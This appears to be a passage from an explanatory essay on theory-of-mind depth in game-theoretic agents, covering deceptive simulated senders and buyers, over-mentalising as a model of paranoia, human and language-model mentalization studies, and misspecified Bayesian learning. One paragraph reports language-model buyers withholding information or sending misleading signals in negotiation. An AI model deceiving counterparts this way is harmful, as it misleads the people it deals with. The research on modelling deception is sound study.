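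The exact formula compares the two policies round by round, holding the sender's offer fixed. In the ultimatum game, it therefore counts refusing an offer of 0.1 as a loss, even if refusing leads to a better offer later.

### Deception in a zero-sum game

The round-by-round comparison is more natural in a second game that Alon and colleagues use, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The computer selects one of two payoff matrices at random for all 12 rounds. In each round, one player picks a row and the other picks a column at the same time. The column player never knows which matrix applies. The row player may know. Both learn their total only at the end, so the column player has to infer the matrix from the row player's moves. These are the row player's gains:

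| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Matrix 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Matrix 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Matrix 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

A DoM(−1) row player assumes that its opponent picks columns at random. If it knows that matrix 1 applies, it prefers the top row, which earns 2 on average compared with 2/3 for the bottom row. In matrix 2 it prefers the bottom row. A DoM(0) column player can therefore infer the matrix from the row player's choice, and it picks the column where it loses nothing.

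A DoM(1) row player in matrix 1 plays the bottom row to suggest that the game is matrix 2. The column player then picks the left column, where it would lose nothing in matrix 2 but loses 4 points in matrix 1. On average, the row player earns 7 points more than the column player.

The deceiver, a DoM(1) row player, is just as helpless against a DoM(2) column player, which recognises the ruse and picks the right-hand column. In that column, the bottom row of matrix 1 loses the row player 2 points. The row player has no model of an opponent that sees through the ruse, so it attributes the column player's choice to the randomness of the softmax rule.

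### Feigned interest in a shop

Buyers can use the same method to get a lower price. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) simulates a buyer that first walks to an apple or an orange and eats it. Its reward is the value it places on the fruit minus the distance to it. A seller that knows the distances but not the buyer's tastes watches this choice and sets a price for each fruit. The buyer must then buy one. The two values add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. Each pair goes through these three stages only once.

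The DoM(−1) buyer considers only its current choice. It usually picks the apple first if the apple's value to it exceeds the distance it must walk. A DoM(0) seller knows this, so if the buyer walks 8 steps to an apple, the seller infers that the apple is worth at least 8 to the buyer and sets the price just below 8.

A DoM(1) buyer anticipates the seller's inference. Suppose the apple is 2 steps away and the orange 8, and the buyer values the apple at 1 and the orange at 9. If we ignore the randomness in the buyer's choices, an honest buyer walks to the orange and gains 1. The seller then charges about 8 for an orange, so the buyer gains another 1 by buying one, for a total of 2.

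If the buyer picks the apple first, it loses 1. The seller infers only that the apple is worth between 2 and 10 to the buyer. It expects the buyer to buy an apple priced at m with probability (10 − m)/8, so its expected income from apples is m(10 − m)/8. This is highest when m is 5, which leaves the orange priced at 5 too. The buyer then buys the orange it wanted all along and gains 4. Its total gain is 3, one more than if it had chosen honestly.

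The simulated DoM(1) buyer uses this ruse when the less desired fruit is close. In less extreme cases, it is only somewhat reluctant to reveal what it likes. If the apple is 7 steps away, the buyer starts to favour it only when an apple is worth about 7.5 to it. The seller, who expects the change at 7, underestimates how much the buyer likes apples and sets too low a price. Alon and colleagues measured how much the buyer's first choice reveals about its tastes using mutual information, a standard measure of how much can be learned about one quantity from another. The DoM(1) buyer's choices reveal considerably less than the DoM(−1) buyer's, especially when one fruit is close.

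These buyers mislead the seller without being programmed to. They plan to maximise their own reward, and misleading the seller is the best way to do so when the seller gains from a high price and the buyer from a low one. If both gained from the same outcome, the buyer could use the same ability to inform the seller.

### Whether a shallow agent can model a deeper one

Adding the DoM(1) sender to the DoM(0) receiver's list of types would protect it from that sender but not from deeper ones, because of the self-reference that Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi describe. A DoM(1) sender models a receiver that considers only random and threshold senders. This model no longer fits a receiver that also considers DoM(1) senders, so the improved receiver sees through the DoM(1) sender. But a still deeper sender could model the improved receiver and mislead it in turn. Each addition to the list raises the depth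 of sender that the receiver can handle, but a limit remains. It also remains when an agent considers every level below its own, as in the original I-POMDP.

By this argument, a receiver cannot have a complete model of a deeper partner's reasoning, but it may be able to predict the partner's behaviour without one. Suppose the receiver's list of sender types includes one that offers 0.4 once and 0.1 from then on, without explaining why, and the receiver gives this type a starting probability of 0.01. After offers of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the probability of this type is about 0.98, because a random sender would make those three offers only once in 1,331 attempts. To use this knowledge, the receiver would also have to know how such a sender reacts to a refusal. A sender who learned of the extra type would vary its offers.

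A receiver could instead learn such reactions from experience. Alon and colleagues cite a method by Yu and colleagues (2021) in which an agent learns a best response to a deeper opponent this way. They point out that the agent cannot recognise when its opponent has become too deep and it needs to learn again.

An agent may also be able to limit its losses without predicting its opponent. The zero-sum game comes from the theory of repeated games with incomplete information. By that theory's standard theorem, if the row player always knows the matrix and the game is long, the column player can keep its average loss close to 1 point per round against any opponent, however deep. The DoM(0) column player loses about 3.5 points per round, half of the 7-point difference. Most of that loss therefore comes from trusting its inference about the row player, and the rest is unavoidable for a player that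 doesn't know the matrix.

Shallow agents' losses in these simulations are therefore less inevitable than the logical argument may suggest. In a finite hierarchy, an agent cannot fully model a deeper one, but how much it loses as a result depends on the game, which types it considers, and whether it plans for the possibility that all of them are wrong.

### When greater depth helps

In the ultimatum game, a DoM(2) receiver does better against a DoM(1) sender than a DoM(0) receiver does. It sees through the imitation and also exploits the sender's shallow model. The DoM(1) sender expects a DoM(0) receiver with a threshold of either 0 or 0.35. A DoM(2) receiver with a threshold of 0 refuses low offers so that the sender takes it for one with a threshold of 0.35. A sender with a threshold of 0.5 then offers more, while one with a threshold of 0.1 was already more generous and changes little.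 The sender still has the advantage, but Alon and colleagues found that the gap in reward was smaller than with a DoM(0) receiver. They report similar results from a pilot version, which had fewer rounds, a higher temperature and no receiver thresholds. Alon, Schulz and colleagues presented the pilot at a workshop in *Between prudence and paranoia*.

Alon and colleagues conclude from the shop simulation that the benefits of deeper models level off, at least in games like this one. A DoM(2) seller knows about the buyer's ruse. When the apple is very close, this seller ignores the buyer's choice and charges the same for both fruits. When the buyer walks a long way for an apple, the seller takes this as strong evidence that the buyer really likes apples. A DoM(3) buyer can do little against such a seller and behaves much like a DoM(1) buyer.

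Deeper models also take more computing time, and they give an agent little advantage if deception is rarely possible. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2020) analyses an evolutionary model in which greater cognitive ability directly reduces fitness but lets individuals deceive less able opponents about their preferences and intentions in some encounters. In the other encounters, both sides see each other's preferences. Under some further assumptions, an outcome that is efficient for the group is stable only if the gain from deviating alone is smaller than the effective cost of deception.

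De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) conclude that reasoning about what others think is especially useful when a negotiation is unpredictable. This is plausible because a negotiator who meets the same situation repeatedly can learn how others respond without reasoning about their beliefs.

All these agents have a programmed depth. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) instead trained neural networks to predict what other agents believe. Two cooperating agents and one adversary moved around a space with two landmarks, one of which was the target. The cooperating agents received signals about their distance from the target, while the adversary could only watch how they moved. The cooperating pair earned more when one of them was close to the target and the adversary was far from it.

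In some versions, agents also received a reward for correctly predicting the other agents' beliefs. When the cooperating agents received it, their average reward rose from 2.21 to 2.76, and the adversary's fell from −15.17 to −17.78. The cooperating agents sometimes swapped landmarks, which makes it harder for an observer to identify the target. When only the adversary received the extra reward, its average reward rose to −14.01, and the cooperating agents' fell to 1.64. Networks that learned to form beliefs about the target, but not about other agents' beliefs, played much like networks with no such training.

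Oguntola and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they come from only five training runs per version in one simple environment. The extra reward also encourages agents to seek situations in which others' beliefs are easy to predict, so the improvement may not come from deeper reasoning during play. Still, the experiment shows that practice in predicting others' beliefs can help both a deceiver and an agent trying not to be deceived.

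The depth of a language model's reasoning is even harder to determine. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) examines bargaining between language-model buyers and sellers with private information. The study's "high-type" buyers, who benefit from staying unrecognised, more often withheld information about themselves or gave misleading signals. The simulated buyer who feigns interest in an apple has a similar incentive. However, another language model labelled the messages, and the study treats those labels as exploratory.

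Such behaviour could come from reasoning about the seller's beliefs or from a bargaining habit. *Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (2025) gives the example of someone who opens a door for a colleague. An onlooker cannot tell whether the person considered what the colleague wants or always opens doors. An experimenter could separate the two explanations in a negotiating agent by changing what the seller can observe. A buyer that reasons about the seller's beliefs should stop feigning interest when the seller cannot see its choice, while a buyer acting from habit would probably continue.

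## How agents with overly deep models misread simple partners

A DoM(2) receiver expects every sender to be either random or a DoM(1) sender that is trying to mislead it. This expectation is correct and earns it money when it meets a DoM(1) sender, but can cost it most of its potential earnings when it meets a sender that just raises its offer after each refusal. This fault is called over-mentalising, a term from psychiatry for drawing excessively convoluted conclusions from other people's social cues.

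Alon and colleagues ran every pairing of agents in their ultimatum game with 20 random seeds and averaged the results. They chose 12 rounds to give the agents enough evidence to identify their partners. They say other thresholds produce similar patterns as long as the sender's and receiver's thresholds add up to less than 1, which leaves room for a deal that benefits both.

### Success against a deceptive sender

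The DoM(2) receiver recognises the DoM(1) sender's imitation and refuses low offers until the sender takes it for a receiver with a threshold of 0.35. Offers are in tenths, so the lowest one such a receiver accepts is 0.4. If the sender never offers more than that, a receiver with a threshold of 0 can collect at most 4.8 over 12 rounds. The deceived DoM(0) receiver in the earlier example collected 1.5.

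One extra level also helps in the trust game, in which an investor sends money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it, and the trustee decides how much to return. *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (2017) includes simulations of investors and trustees who are one level apart. Higher-level investors saw through the trustee's deception and invested less, while higher-level trustees exploited the investor. From level 4 upwards, extra depth no longer changed behaviour qualitatively. The simulations did not pair a deep player with a much simpler one, which is the case where Alon and colleagues found losses.

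### Slow recognition of a random sender

Alon and colleagues found that a DoM(0) receiver takes 2 rounds on average to conclude that a random sender is random. A DoM(2) receiver takes 5, because it must first rule out that the sender could be a DoM(1) agent imitating a random one.

Bayes' rule shows how the possibility of imitation causes the delay. Suppose a receiver assigns a probability of one third to each of three sender types, one of which is random, and needs to be 99% sure that the sender is random. The odds that the sender is random must then rise from 1:2 to 99:1, a factor of 198. For a DoM(0) receiver, the other two types are threshold senders, which almost always open with 0. An opening offer of 0.1 is about 2,000 times as likely to come from a random sender, so one such offer is enough. For a DoM(2) receiver, the other two types are imitators. If each offer is only three times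 as likely to come from a random sender as from an imitator (a figure chosen for illustration), the receiver needs five offers, since 3^4 is 81 and 3^5 is 243.

The receiver probably loses little from the delay. Suppose that it has a threshold of 0 but refuses offers of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for as long as it suspects a trick. A random sender makes each of these offers once in 11 rounds on average, so the receiver loses an average of 0.6/11, or about 0.05, in each round of suspicion. Over three extra rounds it loses about 0.16, compared with the 6 or so it would earn over the whole game by accepting everything.

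### Low offers from a threshold sender

The DoM(2) receiver loses far more with a threshold sender, which opens with an offer of 0. A DoM(1) sender posing as a random one would almost never do this, while a truly random sender does it in one game out of 11. Of the types the DoM(2) receiver considers, only the random sender fits this opening, so a single offer makes the receiver almost certain that the sender is random.

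The receiver then plays the best response to a random sender and accepts low offers. A threshold sender raises its offer only after a refusal, so the offers stay low. The receiver could learn that refusals raise offers only by refusing one, and its model gives it no reason to refuse. Its belief is self-confirming, meaning that it leads to actions whose results never contradict it.

The earnings test gives a rough estimate of the loss. Suppose the sender raises its offer by 0.1 after each refusal and the receiver has a threshold of 0. With a correct model, the receiver earns 3.5, as in the earlier example. The over-mentalising receiver gains nothing from an offer of 0 whether it accepts or refuses. If it accepts, the top of the sender's range falls to 0, and the receiver earns nothing for the rest of the game. If it happens to refuse and then accepts 0.1, it earns at most 1.1. Its wrong model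 therefore reduces its earnings by between 2.4 and 3.5, at least 15 times what it loses through the delay in recognising a random sender.

The payoff formula suggests that a receiver with a threshold of 0.35 would lose less from its wrong model than an undemanding receiver, which never tests the model. It would lose money by accepting any offer below 0.35, so it refuses such offers whatever it believes about the sender, and its refusals happen to push the offers up. This only partly protects it, because it would then accept 0.4, which is worth just 0.05 per round, and earn 0.4 over the last eight rounds. It could have earned 1.05 by waiting one more round for 0.5.

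Alon and colleagues point out that the DoM(2) receiver could exploit a threshold sender by planning with its nested model of such senders, but the strict hierarchy prevents this.

The DoM(0) and DoM(2) receivers also plan differently, which could account for some of the difference in their earnings. The DoM(0) receiver averages over all possible future offers, while the DoM(2) receiver uses an algorithm called IPOMCP, which estimates the value of an action from a sample of simulated futures. However, the DoM(2) receiver's false belief would be enough to explain why it accepts low offers.

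### Suspicion and helplessness

Alon and colleagues discuss both errors under the heading of scepticism and paranoia. They describe the over-mentalising receiver as falsely believing that its partner is maliciously trying to trick it, and losing money as a result. This description fits the receiver that takes five rounds to trust a random sender, because during those rounds it considers the possibility of a trick when there is none. But the receiver soon reaches the correct belief, whereas clinical paranoia persists.

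The receiver that accepts low offers from a threshold sender believes that nobody is trying to influence it and that nothing it does will make a difference, so it isn't suspicious. Alon and colleagues call its behaviour "a form of helplessness" and its policy docile. A paranoid person in the same position would more plausibly refuse the low offers as an insult or a trap, and would benefit from doing so with a threshold sender.

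Both errors arise because the receiver assumes that any sender with a purpose must also have a model of the receiver, so it doesn't consider that a purposeful sender might be simple. Over-mentalising is a good name for this assumption, while paranoia describes only one of its effects, probably the less harmful one. Alon and colleagues also support the psychiatric comparison by pointing out that people with delusions tend to discount evidence against their beliefs. The receiver similarly settles on its belief early and then avoids the actions that could change it. This resemblance is real, but it concerns how a belief survives, whether or not the belief is suspicious.

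The word "malicious" is also stronger than the simulations support. Every sender in the game wants only money, and Alon and colleagues deliberately left out agents that enjoy manipulating others. In their street example, the friend who stages a chance meeting does want to upset you. That inference involves both an extra layer of belief and a hostile goal, but one doesn't require the other. A friend planning a surprise party may reason through just as many layers of "I think that you think" without wanting to hurt you.

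The 2023 workshop version, *Between prudence and paranoia*, placed more weight on suspicion. It used 10 rounds, a temperature of 0.05 and receivers with a threshold of 0. In a note on that version, Alon writes that very deep agents classify random agents as sophisticated deceivers. A figure from the workshop version, reprinted in the 2024 article, shows deep receivers taking much longer to become 99% certain that a random sender is random, and its caption describes them as irrationally paranoid and sustaining losses. The summary that Alon and colleagues published with the workshop version also mentions, in one sentence, that deep receivers are worse at exploiting a naive sender, a problem the 2024 article describes in detail. The two versions agree on the direction of both effects, but they use the same strict hierarchy, so their agreement doesn't show that the effects would persist if the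 hierarchy changed.

### Erratic senders

At a temperature of 0.01, a strange offer from a sender with a purpose is almost certainly deliberate. Alon and colleagues repeated the simulations at a temperature of 1 to see what a deep receiver would conclude when strange offers could also be accidental.

The DoM(0) receiver could barely identify any sender at this temperature, though it still tended to recognise a random sender as random. The DoM(2) receiver attributed the random sender's offers to a DoM(1) sender with a threshold of 0.1 that was choosing erratically. It ruled out a threshold of 0.5 because the offers were too high. A sender with that threshold loses money whenever the receiver accepts an offer of more than half, so it makes such offers less often even when it is erratic.

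The paper describes this imagined sender as benign. The DoM(2) receiver treats random-looking offers as a possible strategy at a low temperature and as noise at a high one. Alon and colleagues conclude that an observer becomes falsely suspicious if and only if the partner's behaviour is ambiguous and the observer reads the ambiguity as intentional. They use this to explain why studies have linked persecutory beliefs to an expectation of noise, and why that expectation isn't enough to make someone see malice.

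The runs show only that, at the high temperature, the receiver no longer takes the odd offers to be part of a plan. By the definition of over-mentalising, its error is still at least as great, because it takes a sender that does not model it at all for one that models its beliefs. The receiver has no variable for malice, so "benign" is an interpretation of its belief about the sender's type combined with the temperature it assumes. Alon and colleagues also report only what the receivers believed in these runs, not how much reward those beliefs lost them.

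Raising the temperature made the senders more erratic and, because the agents know the temperature, also made the receivers expect erratic behaviour. To test whether the receiver's interpretation matters, one could pair the same erratic sender with two receivers, one that assumes a temperature of 0.01 and one that assumes 1. If Alon and colleagues are right, only the receiver that assumes 0.01 should suspect a trick.

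### Partners assumed to be exactly one level below

The most serious objection is that the result follows from the strict hierarchy. A receiver that could consider threshold senders would soon recognise one. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that their agents are prone to over-mentalising because the agents cannot assume anything else about their partners.

They suggest a remedy from behavioural economics, where Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) proposed that people expect a mixture of partners at every level below their own. The probability of a partner who reasons j steps is

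P(j) = (λ^j / j!) / Σ (λ^i / i!)

where λ sets how much reasoning the agent expects in general, and the sum runs over all the levels it considers. If we count DoM(–1) as zero steps, DoM(1) is two steps. There are no DoM(0) senders in the ultimatum game, so a DoM(2) receiver would give simple senders a weight of 1 and DoM(1) senders a weight of λ²/2.

Even a wary receiver of this kind would avoid the trap. With λ = 3, it initially assigns an 82% probability to the sender being a DoM(1) schemer, and 6% each to the random sender and the two threshold types. A first offer of 0 makes a schemer very unlikely, and a threshold sender is 11 times as likely as a random one to make that offer. The probability of a threshold sender therefore rises from 12% to about 96%, and the receiver expects to gain by refusing.

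The mixture fails only if the receiver starts out with a very low probability for threshold senders. Suppose it gives them 1 in 10,000 and splits the rest equally between random senders and schemers. It would need four typical offers to become about 75% sure that it faces a threshold sender. By then it has probably accepted a low offer, and because the top of the sender's range never rises, the correct belief no longer helps it earn more. A rigid expectation about partners can therefore cause much of the same harm as a strict hierarchy.

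Alon and colleagues reply that a mixture may remove the error but makes inference more complex and requires more computation. In this game, the receiver already has a model of threshold senders, so most of the extra computation would go into planning against several kinds of partner at once. The computation required would grow faster in games with more types and levels. They also suggest letting an agent adjust its own depth. After learning that a partner isn't deceptive, the agent could reason less deeply about it to save computation. They speculate that some psychiatric symptoms might come from a delay in this adjustment.

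### How strongly to rely on a model of a partner

Besides being too deep, an agent's model of its partner could have too much influence on the agent's own beliefs. Kaufmann, Gupta and Taylor (2021) varied this influence in *An Active Inference Model of Collective Intelligence*. Active inference is a theory in which perception and action both reduce the mismatch between an agent's model and what it observes. Two simulated agents searched a ring of 60 cells for food. One could sense food very accurately and the other hardly at all, but the weak agent could watch the strong one and infer its own position from what its partner did.

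A number α between 0 and 1 set the strength of this influence. The agent's model of what its partner believed about it had a strength of α², on the assumption that the partner was equally attentive. When α was 0.2, the weak agent settled on a target faster than it did without any model of its partner. The pair did no better, though, unless the agents also gave up their private targets for a shared one.

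Kaufmann and colleagues argue that no single value of α is best in every case. If it is too low, the agent ignores useful evidence. If it is too high, the agent may lock on to the course of a partner that is confidently wrong. The best value also depends on how well the agent can sense food itself. They reach this conclusion by reasoning about the equations. Their simulations tested only two values above zero, 0.2 and 0.5, which produced similar patterns, so no run shows an agent harmed by relying too much on its partner. The argument also concerns the strength of a model rather than its depth, but it supports Alon and colleagues' general point that the right amount of theory of mind depends on the agent's situation.

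### How people and language models treat simple opponents

*A neural signature of adaptive mentalization* (Buergi, Aydogan and colleagues, 2026) studied whether the strict hierarchy describes real players, using repeated games similar to rock-paper-scissors. A level-0 player in these games tends to repeat its recent moves. A level-1 player notices the habit and plays whatever beats it. A level-2 player expects the opponent to look for habits in its own moves, and plays whatever beats the opponent's expected response. Levels here are one higher than the corresponding DoM, so level 3 is equivalent to DoM(2).

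In a study by Buergi and colleagues, people played 40 rounds against each of three computer opponents, at levels 0, 1 and 2, without knowing whether the opponent changed between blocks. The researchers fitted the players' choices with a model that tracks what a player believes about the opponent's level. They estimated that 79% of the players could reason up to level 3, and that about 78% inferred the right level for their opponents. Players scored above chance against all three opponents and did best against the simplest. Most players could reason as deeply as the over-mentalising receiver, but they reasoned less deeply when the opponent was simple.

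Rock-paper-scissors makes this adjustment fairly easy because each player sees the other's move after every round, whatever they chose. Someone who attributes too much strategy to a level-0 opponent will keep predicting the wrong move and can notice this. In the ultimatum game, however, a receiver that accepts an offer never sees what a refusal would have brought. People who adjust well in rock-paper-scissors could therefore still fall into the trap with a threshold sender.

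Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, gave the same kind of task to people and to two language models, GPT-5 and a DeepSeek model. They replaced rock, paper and scissors with the letters J, Q and Z, because language models have biases in the familiar game. Such tests of language models are uncommon. *Mind Your Theory* points out that much work on theory of mind in these models overlooks the choice of a suitable depth and tests only the inference that follows.

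The best depth of reasoning was one level above the opponent's. GPT-5 typically reasoned at that depth against opponents at levels 0, 1 and 2, while DeepSeek and the human players clearly did so only against level 0. They adjusted partially to level 1 and not at all to level 2. With each extra level of the opponent, the average score per round fell by 0.23 points for DeepSeek and 0.03 for the human players, but rose by 0.06 for GPT-5. The clearest failures in this experiment therefore came from reasoning that was too shallow for a deep opponent.

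GPT-5 showed one slight sign of over-mentalising. It scored lowest against the simplest opponent, and by the end of a block, its estimated belief about the opponent's level was also least accurate for that opponent. This could instead be because a habitual player with some randomness is harder to identify.

Sohail and colleagues inferred depth indirectly from players' choices, using a model that Buergi and colleagues developed. Another model described GPT-5's play better once they allowed for the models' complexity. Their main comparison of depths left out the 45% of rounds in which no belief about the opponent exceeded 50%. Players who more often matched their opponents' depth did not score significantly higher. The language models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

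### Explaining paranoia in people

Psychologists have often treated paranoia as a failure of theory of mind, usually based on tests that ask people about characters in a story. Alon and colleagues argue that paranoid people may instead apply too much strategic reasoning to sincere behaviour. They note that the story tests have an important limitation, because test-takers aren't involved in the story and have no reason to ask what the characters think of them.

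The prediction for the proposed experiment with computerised senders is that most people will adjust to each sender's depth, as Buergi and colleagues found in a different game. People with strong paranoid tendencies should switch to deep reasoning faster and take longer to abandon it when a partner turns out to be harmless. Patients with persecutory delusions should make the same errors more often and more rigidly. Drugs that block the D2 and D3 dopamine receptors should reduce the tendency.

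The most distinctive prediction is that paranoid people will do as well as anyone else against a deceptive sender. If they simply reason badly or learn slowly, they should do worse against every kind of sender. Buergi and colleagues offer their method as a way to assess patients, so researchers could look for this pattern in their game. Their published results describe how well people adjust in general and do not settle the claims about paranoia.

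A rival account of paranoia doesn't involve partners. In 2020, Reed, Uddenberg and colleagues, in *Paranoia as a deficit in non-social belief updating*, traced paranoia to a mistaken sense of how changeable the world is. People chose repeatedly among three decks of cards. The best deck changed from time to time, and at one point so did the differences between the decks. More paranoid participants performed worse and tended to switch decks after a win and stay after a loss, as though they expected the odds to change at any moment. Rats behaved similarly after repeated doses of methamphetamine, a drug associated with paranoia in people.

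A deck of cards has no beliefs or intentions, so over-mentalising can't easily explain these mistakes. But the journal's reviewers discussed weaknesses in the evidence. Paranoia scores rose with depression and anxiety scores, which makes it harder to tell which of them is responsible. Two reviewers asked whether a simpler model would explain the choices equally well. The rats' task also lacked the change in the differences between decks that was central to the human experiment. After revisions, two of the three reviewers said the paper had met their concerns, while the third still wanted clearer limits on the comparison between species.

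The two accounts are compatible. A general expectation of sudden change could make a partner's ordinary behaviour look suspicious, and Alon and colleagues list rigid expectations and noisy models of others among the further causes of paranoia. But neither account explains why a paranoid person thinks that other people in particular intend harm. The expectation of change is general, and the senders in the deep hierarchy have no wish to harm anyone.

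An agent may not need a deep model of its partner to be suspicious. Barnby, Dayan and Bell, in *Formalising social representation to explain psychiatric symptoms*, review models of people who judge a partner's motives from past behaviour without considering what the partner thinks of them. Researchers have fitted such models to a repeated game in which one player decides how to split a sum and the other can only guess whether the motive was greed or a wish to harm. The second player can't influence the outcome, so they have no reason to think strategically. In the ultimatum game, a DoM(0) receiver could be paranoid if its list of types included a hostile sender and it gave that type a high probability from the start.

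An experiment could test whether over-mentalising or a general problem with learning causes paranoid behaviour by showing every participant the same series of offers, and telling some that a person makes them and others that a machine draws them at random. Paranoid participants should differ from others mainly when they think a person is involved if the cause is over-mentalising, and in both conditions if it is a general problem with learning. The researchers would also have to ask participants what they think the sender wants, because choices alone wouldn't show whether someone who accepts a series of low offers suspects a plot they can't defeat or thinks that nobody is listening.

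## Why learning does not always correct a wrong model

The over-mentalising receiver never refuses a low offer, so it never learns that refusals raise offers, however long the game lasts. Experience corrects many wrong models, but only if the agent's own actions produce the evidence it needs. Even plenty of evidence may not help an agent if the truth is not among the hypotheses it considers.

### Learning when the true type is missing

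Suppose a partner cooperates in 70% of rounds, at random. A learner considers only two types of partner, one that cooperates in 50% of rounds and one that cooperates in 80%, and starts with equal probabilities for both. After 100 rounds, 70 of them with cooperation, the record is (0.8/0.5)^70 × (0.2/0.5)^30, or about 224, times as likely under the 80% type as under the 50% type. The learner is now more than 99% sure of a false hypothesis, and further rounds will make it more sure.

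Relative entropy, or Kullback–Leibler divergence, determines which false hypothesis a Bayesian learner settles on. If an outcome y has a true probability of p(y) and a hypothesis gives it a probability of q(y), the relative entropy is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · ln[p(y) / q(y)]

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes. It is zero if the hypothesis gives every outcome its true probability, and positive otherwise. In the example it is 0.028 for the 80% type and 0.082 for the 50% type. The difference, 0.054, is the average amount by which each round shifts the logarithm of the odds. Over 100 rounds this adds up to 5.4, the logarithm of 224. Even a tiny difference makes the learner nearly certain if the game lasts long enough.

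This learner only watches, but what an agent sees usually depends on what it does. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extend the result to learners who act. They weight the relative entropy by the learner's own behaviour:

K(θ) = Σ σ(x) · Σ Q(y | x) · ln[Q(y | x) / Q_θ(y | x)]

Here σ(x) is the share of rounds in which the learner takes action x, Q(y | x) is the true probability of outcome y after that action, and Q_θ(y | x) is the probability under hypothesis θ. The outer sum runs over actions and the inner one over outcomes. If the learner's behaviour settles, its beliefs concentrate on the hypotheses with the lowest K for that behaviour. An action it never takes has zero weight in K, so a hypothesis can be completely wrong about that action and still fit the data perfectly.

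### A partner who copies the last move

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how such a hypothesis can survive. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The learner's payoffs are as follows, and its partner's are the mirror image:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Learner cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Learner defects | 5 | 1 |

The learner assumes that its partner cooperates with some fixed probability q, whatever the learner does, and tries to estimate q. Under this model, cooperating earns 3q on average, and defecting earns 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Defecting is better by 1 + q, which is positive for every possible q. The learner doesn't think its moves can influence its partner's, so planning ahead makes no difference and it defects in every round.

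The partner in fact plays tit for tat, which means that it cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. The learner earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, because the partner defects from the second round on. If the learner initially considered all values of q equally likely, its estimate of q after n rounds is 2/(n + 2), which is 17% after 10 rounds and 2% after 100. From the fourth round on, the learner expects the partner to defect, with growing confidence, and checking its forecasts from then on would reveal no error.

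Steady cooperation would have earned 3 per round. Whether that is the best policy depends on the discount factor δ, the value of a reward in the next round relative to the same reward now. Cooperating forever is worth 3/(1 − δ). The main alternative is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, and is worth 5/(1 − δ²). Cooperation is better if 3(1 + δ) > 5, that is, if δ > 2/3. Between 1/4 and 2/3, alternating is best. Below 1/4, the learner values future rewards so little that constant defection is best, so its wrong model does not reduce its total discounted reward.

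A patient learner could easily escape mutual defection. If it cooperated once, it would earn 0 instead of 1 in that round. Its partner would cooperate in the next round, and the two could then earn 3 each per round for the rest of the game. But in the learner's model, cooperating brings an immediate loss and no later gain.

Suppose the learner now cooperates by accident in 10% of rounds. The partner then also cooperates in 10% of rounds, always in the round after an accident. The learner's estimate of q therefore settles at 10%, and it still defects whenever it chooses deliberately, because it expects 1.4 from defection and 0.3 from cooperation. The accidents raise its average earnings from 1 to 1.29, but the learner can only attribute the increase to a partner that cooperates slightly more often.

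In this case, K must weight the rounds by the learner's previous move, because the partner responds to that move. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) describes a suitable version, in which outcomes can depend on a changing state as well as on the current action. Without accidents, the best value of q is 0 and K is zero, a perfect fit. With accidents, the lowest K is 0.33. The data then contain clear evidence against the model, but the learner has no hypothesis that could explain that evidence.

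### Self-confirming and Berk–Nash equilibrium

Economists have two concepts for wrong beliefs that last. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Fudenberg and Levine (1993) describe players whose wrong beliefs survive because nobody tests them. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player follows a strategy (a full plan for every situation) that is a best response to its beliefs. Those beliefs correctly predict what happens when everyone follows their plans, but they may be wrong about situations that never arise.

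A learner can keep a wrong model even when the true type is among those it considers. Suppose it gives a probability of 97% to a partner that always defects and 3% to one that opens with defection and then copies the learner's last move. The partner is in fact a copier, and the discount factor is 0.9. The learner could test the partner by cooperating once, defecting in the next round while it observes the reply, and returning to cooperation if the partner has cooperated. Against a copier, this plan earns 0, 5, 0 and then 3 in every later round, for a discounted total of 26.4. Against a constant defector it earns 9, while always defecting earns 10 against either type. The test is worthwhile only if the probability of a copier is above about 6%, so the learner keeps defecting. Both types respond to this with defection, so the probability stays at 3% forever.

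Knowing what a partner wants can rule out some of these beliefs. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine developed a stricter version of self-confirming equilibrium, in which players use information about their opponents' payoffs to predict replies they have never seen. For example, the program that always pays the labelled price does so because it believes the shopkeeper never gives a discount. If it learned that the shopkeeper had paid only 60 for the part and would rather sell it for 80 than not at all, it would have reason to doubt that belief before testing it. Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) point out that the original concept doesn't capture this reasoning, because it only requires beliefs to fit what players observe.

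Berk–Nash equilibrium covers players whose hypotheses may not include the truth. In Esponda and Pouzo's definition, each player's strategy must be optimal given its belief, and the belief may include only the hypotheses with the lowest K, given the strategies everyone is actually playing. If the players' hypotheses include the true distribution, the lowest K is zero and the equilibrium is also self-confirming. If the data also leave only one possible prediction for every action, including untried ones, it is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could earn more by changing only its own strategy.

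The main difference is that a false belief in a self-confirming equilibrium survives only if it is about something the player doesn't observe, while players in a Berk–Nash equilibrium can keep trying every action and still be wrong about the results.

One of Esponda and Pouzo's examples is an instructor with a wrong model of students. The instructor sees a student's performance, praises or criticises it, and then sees the next performance. In reality, the two performances are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and comments have no effect. The instructor assumes that the next performance will equal the last one plus an effect of the comment and some noise, and estimates the effects of praise and criticism from experience.

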